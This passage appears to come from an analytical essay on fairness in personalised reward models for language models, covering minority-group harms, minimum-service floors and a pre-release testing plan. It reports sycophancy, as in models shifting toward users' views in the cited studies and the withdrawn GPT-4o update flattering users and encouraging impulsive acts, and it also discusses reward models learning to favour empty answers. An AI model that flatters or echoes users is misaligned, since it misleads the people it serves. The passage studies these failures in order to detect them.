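A developer replacing a pooled model could require that no group does worse than before. The old model still works, so users who are worse off after the change have a strong complaint. In the example, a developer following this rule would reject the personalised model that has no check, because minority users fall from 0.60 to 0.50, and accept the version with a fallback. Avoiding losses for any group is also the aim of PAFO, though its experiments gave mixed evidence of gains in every group.

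The rule uses the pooled model as its baseline, so if that model served a group terribly, a new model that is only slightly better for the group will pass. The rule can also block a large gain for most people because of a tiny loss for a few, so in practice developers need to allow small losses, such as half a percentage point.

The result also depends on how developers divide users into groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two equal groups, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Using smaller groups reveals more of these errors but makes the estimates for each group less certain.

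Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A. The model fits one set of weights to all comparisons, so many comparisons about other features can outweigh a unanimous preference. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will rank real answers above empty ones just because all users do.

### A floor of basic service

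A floor guarantees every user a minimum, such as an answer that addresses the question, however the model is personalised. Developers can apply it without comparing one user's gain with another's loss, and they can easily identify a failure. People also hold other services to this standard, and don't excuse a provider from doing the job because a customer has unusual tastes.

But someone has to set the minimum, and the majority's idea of an adequate answer may rule out the concise ones that a minority user wants. Defining the minimum by distance from what most people prefer would be especially unfair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) proposes a set of reward functions whose disagreements mirror those in the population. It gives each function a disagreement score, how often the function contradicts a randomly chosen person on a random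 pair of answers, and proves that removing extreme outliers hardly affects the set's overall accuracy.

If 98% of people prefer longer answers and 2% prefer shorter ones, a reward function for brevity has a disagreement score of 98%, compared with 2% for the majority's. An outlier threshold of 11 times the lowest score, or 22%, excludes the brevity function. No remaining function then represents the minority, although the set's mean squared error rises only from 0 to 0.0004. Halpern and colleagues introduced the score to limit extreme viewpoints, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful reward function from a harmless one that few people share.

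The minimum standard should therefore test whether an answer does the task, not how popular its style is. When the failure is an empty answer, there is the strongest case for applying this standard first, provided that an explicit request for silence can override it. Among the designs that pass, developers can then rule out any that leave an identifiable group clearly worse off than the pooled model did. Average benefit is a reasonable way to choose between the remaining designs.

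### Visible and hidden failures

The harm depends on how concentrated the failures are and on whether users notice them. Suppose a service has 100,000 users who each ask 10 questions a day, and 2% of users have a rare preference. If 0.1% of all answers are empty, the overall success rate is 99.9% and there are 1,000 empty answers a day, regardless of who receives them. If these are spread evenly, each user gets one every 100 days on average. If they all go to the minority, 5% of its answers are empty, and each member gets one every two days on average.

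We can compare these empty answers with an equal number of fluent answers that fit the wrong preference, such as a summary that omits a warning because the model wrongly inferred that the user dislikes caveats. The costs below are illustrative.

| | Empty answers | Fluent answers fitted to the wrong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that users notice | 100% | 20% |
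| Time lost when the user notices | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Time lost when the user doesn't notice | none | 30 minutes |
| Total time lost per day | 1,000 minutes | 24,200 minutes |
| Per minority user | 0.5 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Averaged over all users | 0.01 minutes | 0.24 minutes |

On these assumptions, the fluent failure does about 24 times as much harm, so a developer who replaced every empty answer with a plausible one could make users worse off. The last row also shows that averaging obscures the harm. Twelve minutes a day is a serious loss for 2,000 people, but it comes to about 15 seconds per user across the whole service.

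An empty answer does more harm in an emergency, or when another program uses the output without a person checking it. The one-minute estimate also assumes that asking again works, but a second attempt uses the same user weights and may fail in the same way. If minority users give up on the service, the measured failure rate can fall simply because their failures are no longer counted.

### Evidence of harm from personalisation

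No study has measured these harms for real minority users, but related work shows that personalisation can damage a reward model's safety and reasoning performance as well as affect answer length. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with agreed right answers. Training on Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS made the model much better at predicting the user's choices but lowered its safety and reasoning scores substantially, by up to 20%. Training on TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agree, barely changed the scores.

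Further training of any kind can make a model forget what it learned before, so some of the loss may have little to do with personalisation. The TL;DR result suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation, since that model was also trained further. The two datasets with large losses both use simulated users, and the experiment tested reward models, not the answers of a deployed assistant. The experiment does show that a model can get better at predicting someone's choices while getting worse at recognising unsafe or illogical answers.

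Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth or balance, is the best-documented fluent failure. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that an assistant adapting to each person can appear to represent many views while only repeating each user's own view back to them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100, using questions about contested values. Both models shifted towards the user's position and seldom gave a good reason for changing their own. The test was small, did not involve personalised reward models, and depended on a contestable judgement of what counts as a good reason.

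Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe a 2026 result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia on how training amplifies agreement. The key condition is whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. It follows from the KL-penalised solution in the previous section. If a share p of the reference policy's responses agree with the user, and their average reward is higher by g, then as 1/β increases from zero the share initially grows at a rate of

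p(1 − p) × g

The same expression applies to empty answers, but p is tiny for them, so growth starts very slowly. Agreement is already common in ordinary responses, so even mild optimisation can increase it. Sycophancy is therefore the more likely failure in practice for a model that learns from user approval.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

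User feedback contributed to this. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

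Automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions on different users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user signals. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.

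The case involved a shared model with a pooled signal, so it isn't direct evidence about personalised rewards. But the same tests would be even less likely to catch a failure limited to a minority. If approval among 2% of users fell from 80% to 40%, overall approval would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, and a small gain among the other 98% would hide it. OpenAI's first statement promised more personalisation features so that users could control ChatGPT's behaviour. Settings that users choose are less risky than weights that a model infers from their approval, because users know what they have asked for.

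### What published policies say

In a 2024 paper on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment, Kirk and colleagues propose "personalisation within bounds". As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe it, people can adapt a model to their liking as long as it doesn't break certain values or rules of the community. This puts shared values above individual preferences. Pairwise choices can't express that priority because they record shared values and individual preferences in the same way. The bounds mainly guard against harmful or extreme models. An empty answer breaks no obvious community value, so the bounds would exclude it only if the community's rules also required a minimum of usefulness.

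OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, sets the more specific rule that personalisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level. Guideline is the lowest of the five levels of authority that the October 2025 edition assigns to instructions, after root, system, developer and user. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow this rule but does not require it.

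Under this rule, a model can override a guideline because of context, including a user's history, so it may write shorter answers for someone who seems to prefer them. However, the instruction to follow all applicable requests is at root level, and the accompanying text says that a model that can't fulfil a request should be explicit about it. An empty reply to an ordinary question neither fulfils the request nor states that the model can't, so an inferred preference for brevity doesn't justify it.

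The personalisation rule sets no acceptable failure rate and doesn't require developers to check performance separately for users with rare preferences. It also describes intended behaviour, which can differ from what models do. In OpenAI's evaluations, overall compliance with the *Model Spec* was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those are averages, so a model that scores 87% overall could score much lower for a particular minority.

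OpenAI continues to revise the document. Its *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29.

### A test before release

Developers should write down the thresholds before they see any results, along with what they will do if the model misses them. One reasonable set would require a failure rate below 0.1% in every group and below 1% for every user, with no group more than half a point worse off than under the pooled model. Testers also need the authority to stop a release over a problem that no metric covers, because the warning about GPT-4o came from people who could say only that something felt wrong.

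The developer probes each user's rewards by comparing the score of a short useful answer with the scores of five degenerate ones: an empty answer, a one-word answer, a truncated answer, a repetitive answer, and a fluent reply that ignores the question. This requires no new feedback and little computation. Users for whom any degenerate response scores higher than the useful answer need the closest attention in the next step.

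The developer then generates answers for every user, running the optimised model at the settings planned for release. If 300 answers for a user include no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the user's failure rate is below 1%. When many users are tested, some will have unusually high failure counts by chance. Among 10,000 users with a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 36 will have three or more failures in 300 answers. The developer should retest these users with fresh questions before drawing conclusions. A user with a true rate of 5% would almost always have three or more failures in both tests.

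The developer can test for fluent failures by asking the same factual question under user profiles with opposite opinions and counting how often the facts in the answer change. The developer can also run a safety benchmark with each user's reward and report the lowest scores as well as the average, which would reveal losses like those Dong and colleagues found.

The developer can ask minority users which answers they prefer. A random sample of 500 people contains only about 10 from a 2% minority, so the developer has to recruit them based on their earlier choices. If 400 minority users each make a blind comparison between a personalised answer and the pooled model's, the standard error of the share who prefer the personalised answer is about 2.5 percentage points. The same users can also choose between an empty answer and a short useful one, which directly tests whether the model has extrapolated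 wrongly.

The developer should test the fallback by feeding the system empty and off-topic answers and confirming that it replaces them. After release, if a user's fallback rate exceeds a preset limit, the system should switch that user to the pooled model until someone finds the cause.

**Users need a visible way to correct the model.** They should be able to say that an answer was too short, set a preferred length and turn personalisation off. A correction has to take effect immediately, and adding it to the training data as one more comparison won't achieve that. In the earlier example of 30 choices, a single choice of the longer answer brought the unpenalised weight to −3.4 per 100 words. If the normal answer has 100 words and the reference policy returns an empty one once in a million times, the best policy at a β of 0.1 would still return an empty answer almost every time. An explicit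 request for longer answers should therefore override the inferred weight, and the developer can refit the weight later.
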